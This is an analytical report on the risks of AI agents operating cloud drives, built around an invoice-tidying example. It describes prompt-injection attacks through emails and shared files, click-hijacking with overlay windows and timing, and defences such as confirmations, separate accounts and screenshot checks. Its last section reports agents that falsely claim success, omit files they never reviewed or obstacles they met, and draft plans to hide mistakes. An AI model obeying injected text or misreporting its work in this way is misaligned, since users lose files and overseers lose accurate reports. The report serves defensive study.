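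This is real progress, but zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with the result. Real attackers keep the emails that work and send them to thousands of people, so the attacks people face aren't a random sample.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed instructions directly into the chat, but failed more often when the instructions arrived through tools and outside content. Agents that operate cloud drives are exposed to this second kind of attack. According to ITPro, OpenAI had earlier given its Atlas browser a model trained on attacks, along with a process for finding and fixing new ones quickly. OpenAI describes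 prompt injection as an open challenge for agents.

Warning an agent about hostile instructions does not reliably stop it from following them. Reco, a security vendor, planted a fake internal note in a customer record that an agent running Fable 5 would read. The agent had standing instructions to treat such records as data and never follow instructions in them, but it followed the note and looked up another company's deals. This is a single case, but Liao and colleagues found a similar result. When they tested a defensive prompt on their 50 hardest cases, attacks on two agents still succeeded about half the time.

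In tests of two ready-made detection systems, LlamaFirewall and PromptArmor, the best version caught only 30% of the hostile passages. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to favour the user's instructions over outside text, still followed the attacker's instructions in about half the tasks.

AINews reports that Perplexity's own detector, BrowseSafe, scored about 0.91 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Perplexity calculated the score on its own collection of web pages, and recommends using the detector alongside confirmations and other checks. An email about tidying a drive is hard for any detector to catch. Rousseau suggests watching for phrases such as "handle this for me", but people write that to their colleagues every day, and users would soon switch off a detector that stopped the agent each time.

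### Asking the user first

A confirmation prompt can stop an attack that has already fooled the model. Operator, an agent that OpenAI released in 2025, had two such checks: a request for permission before critical actions and a warning when it suspected a prompt injection. Liao and colleagues found that the attacks' average success rate across all three websites was 7.6% if the user stopped every attack that the checks flagged, compared with 30.9% if the user approved everything.

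These figures assume either a perfect supervisor or a useless one, and most people probably fall somewhere in between. Even with the perfect supervisor, 16% of the attacks to damage data through OwnCloud succeeded, because Operator did the harm without alerting the user at the right moment. In the 50 hardest cases, run from the beginning, the detector's warnings about suspected injection stopped 30 attacks, while routine permission requests stopped only 3.

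Routine approval requests also wear people down. If an agent asked before each step of the invoice job, the user would have to approve 6 deletions and 34 moves. By the thirtieth prompt, many people would click "yes" without reading, and might approve a hostile request to share the folder. Asking once for the whole batch is easier on the user, but the prompt then has to list the files and destinations clearly enough for a wrong one to stand out.

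When an agent uses a connector, the software can build the approval prompt from the actual request, which contains the file IDs and the address of anyone who is about to gain access. If the agent clicks on the screen instead, the software has only the position of the click and the model's explanation. If a hostile email has led the model to treat a harmful action as tidying up, the user may see a request to tidy up. An attacker may also be able to change the screen after the user approves the click but before the agent makes it.

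A good confirmation prompt would show the source of the proposed action. A user who sees that Comet is about to trash 200 files because of an email from an unknown address has a fair chance of stopping it. Rousseau recommends explicit confirmation for each destructive action, including mass deletion and emptying the trash. According to Swipe Insight's summary, Brave advises checking each proposed action independently against the user's original request.

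Checking an agent's actions against the user's request works better when the request is precise. Sharing the folder with a stranger is plainly not part of removing 6 duplicates, but deleting loose files could easily pass as one of "my recent organization tasks". Liao and colleagues found that more specific user instructions also lowered the success rate of attacks, so it is worth taking an extra minute to name the folder and say what the agent should do with it.

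### Limiting what the agent can reach

All of these defences depend on a model or a person noticing the attack. Limits on access work even if nobody notices, because the drive's servers refuse requests that exceed them.

Such limits are hard to apply to a browser in which the user has signed in, because the sign-in identifies the person but not the task. Google's servers treat a request from the user's account as the user's own, whether the user or an agent clicked. The same session opens the invoice folder, old tax returns and everything colleagues have shared. Blocking the drive's web address would stop the invoice job, while allowing it gives the agent access to the whole drive.

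The agent's software cannot easily keep the browser on one folder's page, because the drive's search box, side menu and "move to" window all lead elsewhere, and the software receives only the position of each click. Telling the agent in its instructions to stay in one folder may also fail, because the model could follow the attacker's text instead.

A connector is easier to restrict, because each request names a file. Google's programming interface has a permission limited to files that the user has picked or the program has created. This limit works only if the agent has no other way to reach the rest of the drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a visual browser, a terminal and connectors to services such as Google Drive. Restricting the connector would achieve little if the browser were also signed in to the user's full account.

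The most practical limit for an agent that clicks is a separate account. The user creates a second Google account, shares only the invoice folder with it, and signs the agent's browser in to that account alone. The agent then can't reach the user's other files, whatever it reads. The new account also has an empty inbox and an address that strangers don't know, so it would be hard to reach with an attack like the one on Comet.

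This arrangement makes the job more awkward. The agent would not own the duplicates, so it could not trash them and would have to put them in a subfolder for the user to delete. This is a useful safeguard, since the user sees all 6 files before deleting them. The user would also have to share the private archive with the second account while the agent moves the other 34 invoices into it, then remove that access.

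The second account still needs permission to edit, so the agent could overwrite an invoice, or share one unless the owner has forbidden sharing. The suppliers' PDFs are also still in the folder. If one of them contains hostile instructions, the agent could send that supplier the other 39 invoices, which show its competitors' prices.

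## When the screen does not show what the click will hit

An agent that clicks can trash the wrong invoice even if no file contains hostile text. Its last screenshot may leave out a detail that matters, such as who can open a folder, or the page may have changed since the client took the screenshot. A newer screenshot helps if the page has changed, but it will leave out the same details.

### What the screenshot leaves out

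Google Drive's web page loads a long folder in batches as the user scrolls. Make Tech Easier's *How to See the Number of Files in a Google Drive Folder* advises scrolling to the bottom before pressing Ctrl+A, because otherwise the count covers only the files loaded so far. In *How to select a large amout of files at once*, VictorRayan ran into the same limit when importing a large collection from Google Drive into Dropbox. Ctrl+A selected only the loaded files, and scrolling automatically to the end of the list crashed the computer.

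A list of 400 invoices will not fit on one or two screens, so an agent that selects everything and drags it to the archive may move only the first batch. It may also miss duplicates, because in a list sorted by date, two copies of one invoice could be 200 rows apart and never appear in the same screenshot. To catch them, the agent has to remember the names it has scrolled past.

Files with long names can also be hard to tell apart. "Harbour Supplies invoice 1017 March original.pdf" and "Harbour Supplies invoice 1017 March corrected.pdf" may look the same in a narrow column that cuts both off after "March". Widening the window might reveal the difference, but the agent has to suspect a problem first.

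Files with identical names cause problems even for programs that could distinguish them by file ID. A user of rclone, a command-line tool for copying files between online stores, reports in *Unable to move Native Google Docs of the same name* that moving three Google Docs with the same name to a shared drive left only one file. The user suspected that rclone was identifying files by name instead of ID. According to MetaCtrl's *Google Drive*, a help page for the sync program Autosync, the program skips files with the same name because it can't determine which is the right one. If their contents are also identical, it keeps one copy and deletes the rest. The software library react-native-cloud-storage uses the first file that Google returns, unless the developer has chosen to get an error message instead.

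Refusing is the safest of these policies. An agent that clicks is more likely to do what the library does and take the first row it noticed. It may be able to tell the files apart by date or size. If not, it has to open them.

Sharing settings are mostly out of view. A row in the file list may have an icon showing that a folder is shared, but finding out with whom takes more clicks. A program can query Google to check whether inherited permissions are switched off for a file. But an agent using the screen to move invoices into "Archive" or "Archive 2026" can only guess from the folder names who will be able to read them, unless it opens the sharing settings first. Other software often has the same problem. *OpenComputer* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents on desktop tasks, reports that many conditions for success are hidden in an application's internal state, so the system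 checks results with programs that inspect that state.

### Clicks that miss

An agent can also misjudge the position of a plainly visible target. In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) created 48,000 tests by placing the same few icons at 1,600 positions on screenshots of real software, and asked five models to click on the icons. Each model had "blind zones", areas of the screen where its accuracy dropped even though the icon and the instruction were the same.

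The team then marked the worst fifth of the screen for each model as its blind zones and looked at the model's results on ScreenSpot-Pro, an existing test that uses professional software. Accuracy was 7 to 16 percentage points lower for targets inside the blind zones. To rule out that those targets were simply harder, they shifted the images so that targets crossed the boundary. Moving a target into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, while shifts that kept the target on the same side of the boundary changed accuracy by less than one point.

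The models were fairly small open ones, and the best found only about half the targets in ScreenSpot-Pro, so the figures are a poor guide to the accuracy of a commercial agent. But the finding matters for file lists, because scrolling moves the same invoice to a different part of the screen. Misses also matter more in a list, because a click one row too low selects another invoice, while a click that misses a button often hits empty space and does nothing.

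One remedy is to have separate software check the target. *Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the image around the click with a check of the agent's stated reason for clicking. The image check catches clicks on the wrong target well, and the reason check catches dangerous intentions behind harmless-looking buttons. However, whoever runs the agent has to build and maintain a collection of approved targets and intentions. The image check would also have trouble telling apart two rows that differ by one digit.

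### The gap between looking and clicking

A screenshot can go out of date before the agent clicks, even if the model reads it perfectly. The observation-to-action gap is the delay between capturing a screenshot and sending the click based on it. Most of this delay comes from the model working out what to do. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured a mean gap of 6.51 seconds (range 3.18 to 13.23) for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop software.

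Ten tasks with one model is a small sample, and a faster model would shorten the gap. But *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found similar delays, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, in six Android agents.

A person who sees a list move can stop before clicking, but an agent sees nothing between screenshots. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes this weakness. A click can hit the wrong target even without an attacker. In an example from Qian and colleagues, an agent tries to send a message just as a phone call comes in, and its tap answers the call. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertisement on the Forbes home page that loads late and covers part of the area an agent was about to click. In a drive folder sorted with the newest files first, a colleague's upload would push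 every invoice down a row.

The agent also moves rows itself when it trashes an invoice, because the rows below move up. If Google's sample client receives a single model reply with actions to trash the files in rows 3 and 7, its click on row 7 will hit the file that used to be in row 8.

An agent can also take a screenshot too early. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, recorded how long the screen took to settle after each action in OSWorld tasks. The median was 1.22 seconds, but 1% of actions took 15.8 seconds or more. Google's sample client waits about six seconds at most, so it would sometimes capture a half-loaded folder.

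Some messages appear and vanish between two screenshots. In a test from *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a page briefly showed an instruction to click "Refresh" after an error. An agent that relied on the current screenshot missed the instruction and kept clicking "Login". On a cloud drive, an agent could miss a brief notice that a file move had failed.

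A faster model would not fix all of these problems. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, distinguish four ways for timing to spoil an action:

- The agent never sees the evidence, as with the vanished message.
- It acts on an old observation although a newer one is available.
- The page changes after the agent has committed to the click.
- The click arrives after the opportunity has passed.

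In one comparison, Chen and Wang gave an agent the same changing observations on the same schedule in two conditions. The agent succeeded in 96% of runs when its chance to respond stayed open, but in only 29% when the task continued without waiting for its response.

### How often a change would matter

Suppose that colleagues working in a shared folder change what it shows at random moments, once every two minutes on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of 6.51 seconds is

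1 − exp(−6.51 / 120) ≈ 5.3%.

Over 40 actions, each with the same gap, the chance that a change falls into at least one of the gaps is

1 − exp(−40 × 6.51 / 120) ≈ 89%.

This illustrative example assumes a two-minute interval, but real colleagues tend to work in bursts, perhaps uploading ten files in a minute and then none all afternoon.

Most changes would also miss the target. In OSWorld runs with an ordinary agent, Su and colleagues found that something on the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2% of actions aimed at a particular spot. These figures suggest that roughly 1 change in 14 affects the target, which would lower the 89% to about 14%.

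When a new file appears at the top of a drive folder's list, it moves every row beneath it, while one at the bottom moves nothing. An agent working in a busy folder could therefore lower the risk of clicking the wrong file by sorting the list so that new files appear at the end.

### Deliberate interference

An attacker can deliberately time a change to fall between the agent's screenshot and its click. Xu tested three methods, each taking effect one second after the screenshot. All three require the attacker to be able to run code in the user's session already, for example through a malicious program or browser extension. Such an attacker could often delete files from a synced folder without involving the agent. For most drive users, hostile text in a shared file is a more realistic threat, because the attacker doesn't need access to their computer. Xu's attacks are more useful as a hard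 test of defences.

In the first method, a new window covers part or all of the screen. Xu tested Claude Opus 4.6 with three kinds of window, running 45 trials of each, on tasks that included deleting a file. A full-screen window captured the click in 30 trials. A banner in the corner and a warning box in the middle never captured it, although the warning box usually stopped the agent from continuing.

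The second method uses a window that stays hidden during the screenshot and then appears over the target. In all 45 trials, Claude's click on "Place Order" on a shopping page hit the attacker's button instead. One version of the button was labelled as confirming a $9,999 transfer. The attack worked less often on GPT-4o (57.8% of trials) and never on Qwen3.6-plus, but only because those models' clicks landed slightly lower. An attacker who knew which model was running could move the window to cover the spot where that model clicks.

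The third method changes the web page itself. A transparent layer over the page catches the click and sends the form to the attacker, while the page looks unchanged. The attack worked in every trial with Claude and Qwen3.6-plus and in 91.1% of trials with GPT-4o.

Attackers need less access in the browser and Android studies that Xu builds on. Jiang and colleagues assume only that the agent visits a web page the attacker controls. Qian and colleagues used an ordinary-looking Android app with no dangerous permissions. While the agent was reasoning, the app brought another app to the front. The agent's tap then landed in that other app, because Android delivers a tap to whatever is at those coordinates. The method redirected single taps in every test, and longer attacks deleted files.

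An outsider can't normally add code to Google's or Dropbox's pages. But anyone who can edit a shared folder can upload or rename a file, which may move the rows without any code. To make an agent delete a particular invoice this way, they would have to guess when the agent was about to click.

### Looking again before the click

Xu's defence takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the model received. It makes three comparisons, and any one of them can cancel the click.

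The software first checks the target area, a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click. It calculates a structural similarity score, which is 1 for identical images, and cancels the click if the score is below 0.92. Harmless changes, such as a moving cursor, scored above 0.97 in Xu's tests. The full-screen window scored 0.632, and the window that rose over the target scored 0.540 on average.

Next, the software compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels have changed noticeably. On a quiet desktop, fewer than 0.05% of the pixels changed each second, while even the corner banner changed 1.1%. Last, it compares the lists of open windows before and after to find any new window with a word such as "alert" or "warning" in its title.

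The check stopped all 180 attacks that used a covering window or a hidden one, and took less than 0.1 seconds each time. The two image comparisons caught all of them without the list of windows. Against the transparent layer, the check cancelled only 1 click in 45, because comparing screenshots can't reveal a change that leaves every pixel the same. Xu attributes that one cancellation to flicker in the browser.

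Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but 30 trials are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of nearly 10%. A rate that high would cancel about four clicks in a 40-click job.

Su and colleagues later tested the check on ordinary tasks with no attacker. On OSWorld, where the screen rarely changes by itself, their main agent succeeded in 67.3% of runs with the check and 66.3% without it. On 49 web tasks with pages that kept changing, its success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with the check. They explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. The check was also slower in their system, at 1.4 seconds per click. The web results varied by about four points between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the check clearly didn't help.

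The researchers' own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to monitor the screen continuously. Before a click, it checks whether the target is still there, whether something now covers it, and whether it has changed in a way that matters. It can cancel the click or interrupt the main model's reasoning, and it signals to the agent when the page has settled. On the changing web pages, the agent succeeded in 44.2% of runs with NightWatch. When the researchers switched off its ability to cancel clicks, the share of actions whose target had changed rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. On OSWorld, it cancelled only about 3 actions per 100 tasks, which suggests such a monitor is most useful in a folder where several people are working.

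After cancelling a click, the agent doesn't always have to start again. If an invoice has moved down a row, the agent has still chosen the right file and only needs its new position. Chen and Wang tested this by asking an agent to click a moving balloon. At higher speeds, the agent missed every time it aimed at the balloon's original position. Updating the position just before the click made it hit every time, with no change in response time.

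Software can update the position only if it can recognise the target. If two files called "Invoice 1017.pdf" swap places, the new screenshot may look just like the old one, in which case neither Xu's check nor a model watching the screen could detect the swap.

### Reading the page's structure

A browser keeps a structured description of each page, which lists its buttons, text and links. Software can use it to select an element directly instead of clicking at screen coordinates. Jiang and colleagues compared these two approaches in ten open-source agents, using nine pages they had built and five real websites. Each page changed while the agent was deciding what to do.

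The seven agents that clicked by coordinates failed in all 14 cases. The three that selected elements passed the five cases in which the layout changed. If a button moved, they still found it, and if it disappeared, the action failed instead of hitting something else. But they failed in the other nine cases, such as when a price changed or a login code expired. The equivalent on a drive would be a colleague giving a contractor access to the archive folder just before the agent moves the invoices there.

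To deal with such cases, Jiang and colleagues built a monitor that records changes to the page's structure and layout while the model is reasoning. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. When they added it to one of the agents and ran each case ten times, it prevented every failure, although about 0.13 seconds still passed between the last check and the click. Warning the agent to be careful about page updates made no difference.

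Such a monitor might also detect the transparent layer that defeated Xu's check, and Xu recommends adding one. It can't detect other windows on the desktop, so an agent that works outside the browser would still need the screenshot comparison. In a busy folder with a change every two minutes, the monitor would cancel about 2 of the 40 clicks, even though most of the changes were harmless.

The structure can also be out of date if the software reads it before the page updates and takes the screenshot afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected 42 such cases from 11 live websites, involving clocks, counters and tickers. Four open models repeated the outdated text in 38 to 88% of the cases. The models could read screenshots well enough, since they read at least 94% of a larger set from websites correctly when given only the screenshot. On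 a drive, an agent might see the new file name in the screenshot and still act on the old one from the structure.

In tasks of two or more steps, agents that began with such a wrong click recovered at most 3% of the time, even though everything they read afterwards was accurate. Telling the models to trust the screenshot barely changed what they clicked. The best remedy Zhang and colleagues tried was to crop the screenshot to the chosen element, ask a model whether it was the right one, and search the screen again if it wasn't. In one set of web tests, this took about two extra queries per action and still left errors in more than half of the cases with conflicting text.

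### Selecting by file ID

Operating systems have long had a similar problem with files. A program might check the file at a path and then open a different one because someone replaced it in between. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to keep a reference to the checked file instead of looking it up again by name.

On Google Drive, an agent can identify a file by its ID instead of its place on the screen. To move an invoice through a connector, the agent sends the invoice's ID with the IDs of the folders to add and remove, so the row order, column width and any windows on the screen don't affect which file moves. *StateAct* (2026) builds a whole agent around this approach. The main agent works directly with a program's data and, only when necessary, passes a job to a helper that uses the screen.

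An agent that has to click can still make some use of IDs. A Google Drive folder's web address contains the folder's ID, and Google's sample client sends the model the address with each screenshot. If the user supplies a link to the private archive, the agent can open the link and compare the ID before moving anything, so it doesn't have to choose between two folders called "Archive".

Using an ID ensures that the agent acts on the file it chose, but not that it chose the right one. If the agent decides from the names alone that two different bills are duplicates, it will trash a bill the user needs, even if it uses the correct ID. The file can also change after the agent examines it. The accountant might save a correction to one copy of invoice 1017 just after the agent finds the two copies identical, and the agent could then trash the corrected one.

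In March 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a browser feature that would carry out an action only if a stated condition still held, such as the target having the same identity or position. Browsers had no such feature at the time. A drive could likewise accept a request to trash an invoice only if the invoice's version number had not changed since the agent compared the copies. The accountant's correction would change the number, so the drive would reject the request.

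## When the agent's report is wrong

An agent that misreads a row and trashes the wrong invoice will normally report that it removed a duplicate. Agents also report success when their own records contain a failure message, and sometimes when they never attempted the work. A user who wasn't watching may have only the final report to judge the work by.

### False success and other misleading reports

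Suppose the agent has to move 34 invoices to the private archive, and Google Drive rejects two of the moves. The agent might end with any of these reports:

- "All 34 invoices are in the archive." This is a false success, a claim that the task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not.
- "I moved 32 invoices, but two would not move." This is an honest failure, and the user knows what remains to be done.
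- "I moved invoices to the archive and tidied the folder." Each statement may be true, but the agent has omitted the obstacle it met.
- "Nobody else can open the archived invoices." If the agent never looked at the sharing settings, this claim goes beyond what it checked, even if it turns out to be true.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of false success that is close to drive work. An upload tool reports that three files succeeded and two failed, but the agent tells the user that it uploaded all five. The example comes from the benchmark's labelling guide and illustrates a category of error, not something an agent actually did. Most of the benchmark's 596 agent runs are synthetic, with errors inserted on purpose, so they can't show how often agents make false reports.

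The guide applies the same label when a tool returns no clear result and the agent claims success anyway. An agent that works through the screen will often lack a clear result, because the page may still be loading when it takes its last screenshot.

The report on the run that lost invoice 1017 was also a false success, although its totals were correct.

### Claims compared with a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success by comparing agents' claims with the results of automatic checks in two existing benchmarks. In tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani took 9,876 runs by eight model families from the public leaderboard. A program had checked whether each run left the database in the state the task required, and 1,730 had failed.

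Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as claims of success, and phrases such as "unable" or "I cannot" as admissions of failure. Messages with both or neither counted as ambiguous. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Advani checked 200 cases by hand, and the automatic labels matched the human ones in 91.5% of them.

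False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks. Most runs succeeded, so about one run in ten was a false success. Their share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with two Claude models at around 30 to 35%.

In the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the state independently, whereas in the other two domains only the agent could change the database. A second party who can check may discourage false claims, but Advani had only one such domain, which had 15 false successes and differed from the others in other ways. The accountant in the invoice job could also see whether files had moved, but isn't in the conversation while the agent works, so there is little reason to expect the same benefit.

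The second benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, shopping and music. An agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its prose. Advani excluded runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that always write "success". In 1,425 of the remaining 1,879 failed runs (75.8%), the agent wrote "success". This rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2%, and lowest on the hardest, at 70.1%.

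The 75.8% figure covers only failed runs by two agent designs, so it isn't the chance that a task ends in a false claim. The models are also old: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

The agents in both benchmarks didn't look at a screen. They called tools and received data or text in return, much like an agent that reaches a drive through a connector. An agent that clicks may get less feedback, since it can miss an error notice that appears between screenshots. The benchmark percentages probably don't apply to drives, but an agent's confident closing message deserves no more trust there.

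### Files the agent never opened

An agent can stop a long, dull job early even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested whether agents admit to stopping early. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as auditing a billing service's code or turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The files for each task fit in every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers didn't break tools, hide files or tell agents to cheat, and they asked each agent in the instructions to explain how it had chosen the scope of its review.

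The researchers then checked each agent's record to see which files it had read. They used a lenient test, counting a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the agent's report with the list of touched and untouched files.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file untouched. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the untouched files in 213, and admitted the review was incomplete in 152. Its report was therefore misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs. The rate among incomplete runs ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

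The models' reports were misleading in different ways. When Grok-4.6 left a review incomplete, its report falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of cases and didn't mention the gap in 65.9%. A test that counted only false claims would have made it look like one of the most honest models.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents missed more of them when they skipped files. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a complete review, it missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it touched every file. It missed even more, 76.8%, in runs where it admitted a gap, but those users at least knew to look further.

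Delegating the work did not make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required some agents to pass parts of the review to subagents, helper agents that report back to the main one. More of these runs touched every file, but when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

The high rates partly reflect the choice of tasks. Smaller and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers used larger ones. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

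Of the findings on false reports, this one seems the most likely to apply to cloud drives. Looking for duplicates among 400 invoices is similarly tedious, and the drive's web page makes it harder by loading the list in batches. An agent that stopped scrolling after the first batch could report that it had checked the whole folder. The user would have no reason to doubt the report, since a folder with a few remaining duplicates looks much like one with none.

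### Reports from real jobs

Benchmark tasks can be harder or stranger than everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, He and colleagues sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They compared the claims in each report with the agent's record up to that point. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 57 contained three or more such claims.

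These figures include errors other than false claims of success, since a report on a finished job can still give a wrong count or name a cause that the agent never established. The 37.24% is therefore not comparable with Advani's rates, which cover only claims that a task is complete.

Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. The largest group, 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to a different place from the one the user needed, and reported "Done". An agent on a cloud drive makes the same mistake if it moves 34 invoices into "Archive 2026", the folder shared with the sales team, and reports that they are in the archive when the user meant a different folder.

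Another agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added only 4, for a total of 10. A miscount like this is easy to correct, but on a cloud drive the user may check only the count.

Resolving a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, though half of the cases took less than 5.6 minutes. Developers can usually go back to an earlier version of their code, but a drive user may not learn that a report was false until after the trash has been emptied.

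Those cases came to light because a user objected. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues studied which failures users notice. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't expected. The posts contained 6,623 separate complaints, of which 679 (10.3%) were about agents reporting actions they had not taken. One user later discovered that an agent had changed only 14 of the 15 files it reported changing.

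The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their actions. Most of the posts came from coding forums, and people can only complain about failures they notice.

Mittal and colleagues then showed 73 experienced users short descriptions of different failures and asked how serious and how noticeable each would be. Users generally thought the more serious kinds of failure would be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They considered reports of actions that never happened both serious and hard to spot. Each kind of failure had only 14 to 17 ratings, and these were opinions about scenarios rather than a test of whether people catch false reports. Still, the result fits the invoice job, where a false report removes the user's main reason to check.

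### Asking another model to check

A company that runs thousands of agents can't have people read every report, so it may use a second model, called a judge, to decide whether each job succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using five sets of instructions. Accuracy is measured by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

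The highest score from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Sonnet scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, including details the agent never had.

The judges were reacting to the agent's wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion when the agent ended with a confident message than when it admitted failure, whatever the database showed. A judge can reasonably believe an agent that admits failure, but it is a mistake to treat a confident claim as equally good evidence.

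Advani also reports that judges did badly on AppWorld, where they saw only the agent's list of requests and the best score was 0.54. This is weaker evidence of poor judging than it seems, because all 200 runs had failed and a judge that correctly called every one unfinished would still have scored about 0.5.

A simple program that learned which words and word pairs accompany false success did better on tau2-bench, scoring 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If people could review only one run in ten, the program's choices would include 72% of the false successes, while the best judge's would include 13%. Half of the program's alarms were false. It also relied on the vocabulary of each business, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or vice versa. A version for cloud drives would need its own labelled examples.

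Newer models can do better if they compare each claim with the record. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each work report along with the agent's earlier messages and actions. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of them. They then built FaithDetector, which guides the same model through known types of misreporting and requires evidence for each judgement. It found 87.0%, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same team built the detector and labelled the claims, which may inflate the result, but the improvement over the plain request is large.

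For an agent that clicks, much of that record consists of screenshots, and a judge that reads them will miss whatever they leave out.

### What AI companies report about their own models

OpenAI released two new models in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but on two they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

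In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the models, which describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". "Known" implies that the models had come across the obstacles and left them out. A drive user could ask the agent for a list of every file it could not open, move or delete. The Codex result suggests that such an instruction might help, although it comes from a coding agent.

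Misreporting by an AI model had already contributed to a delayed release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* relays a September Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped its plan to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had and had not done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication of its actions.

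OpenAI has also found models planning to conceal problems. During a long job, a model may write a summary to continue from later. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that some summaries from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol contained instructions to hide mistakes or other bad behaviour. One agent that couldn't find historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those for GPT-6 Astra. These summaries were written in training, so the figures aren't rates of false reports to customers.

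That fall is encouraging, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. GPT-6.2 later omitted obstacles from its reports more often, which shows that progress on one kind of dishonesty doesn't guarantee progress on another.

Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores the Claude 5 models on "false completion claims" in their system cards, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If Opus 5 divided a large folder among several subagents, one subagent's false claim of success could end up in the final report.

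Anthropic also describes a newer model, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often follows a developer's instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This matters mainly when the company running the agent has a reason to mislead the user, which is less likely when the user is tidying their own drive.

### Why agents claim success

Models misread screenshots and repeat outdated text from a page, which must account for some of the false reports from agents that work through the screen. Screen errors can't explain the results from tau2-bench and AppWorld, where the agents didn't use screens, so more accurate screen reading would remove only part of the problem. Agents also misread text. Wrong accounts of numbers, actions and test results made up 13.3% of the corrected claims that Yang and colleagues classified.

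Agents also assume that an action worked because they took it. In 56 of the 339 corrected claims, an agent had made a real change or passed a limited test and then claimed a further result that didn't follow. One agent added commands to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The program discarded every command because each began with a comment, and the user got the same errors as before. An agent operating a cloud drive could easily make a similar mistake with Google's sample client, which reports an error only if the click itself fails.

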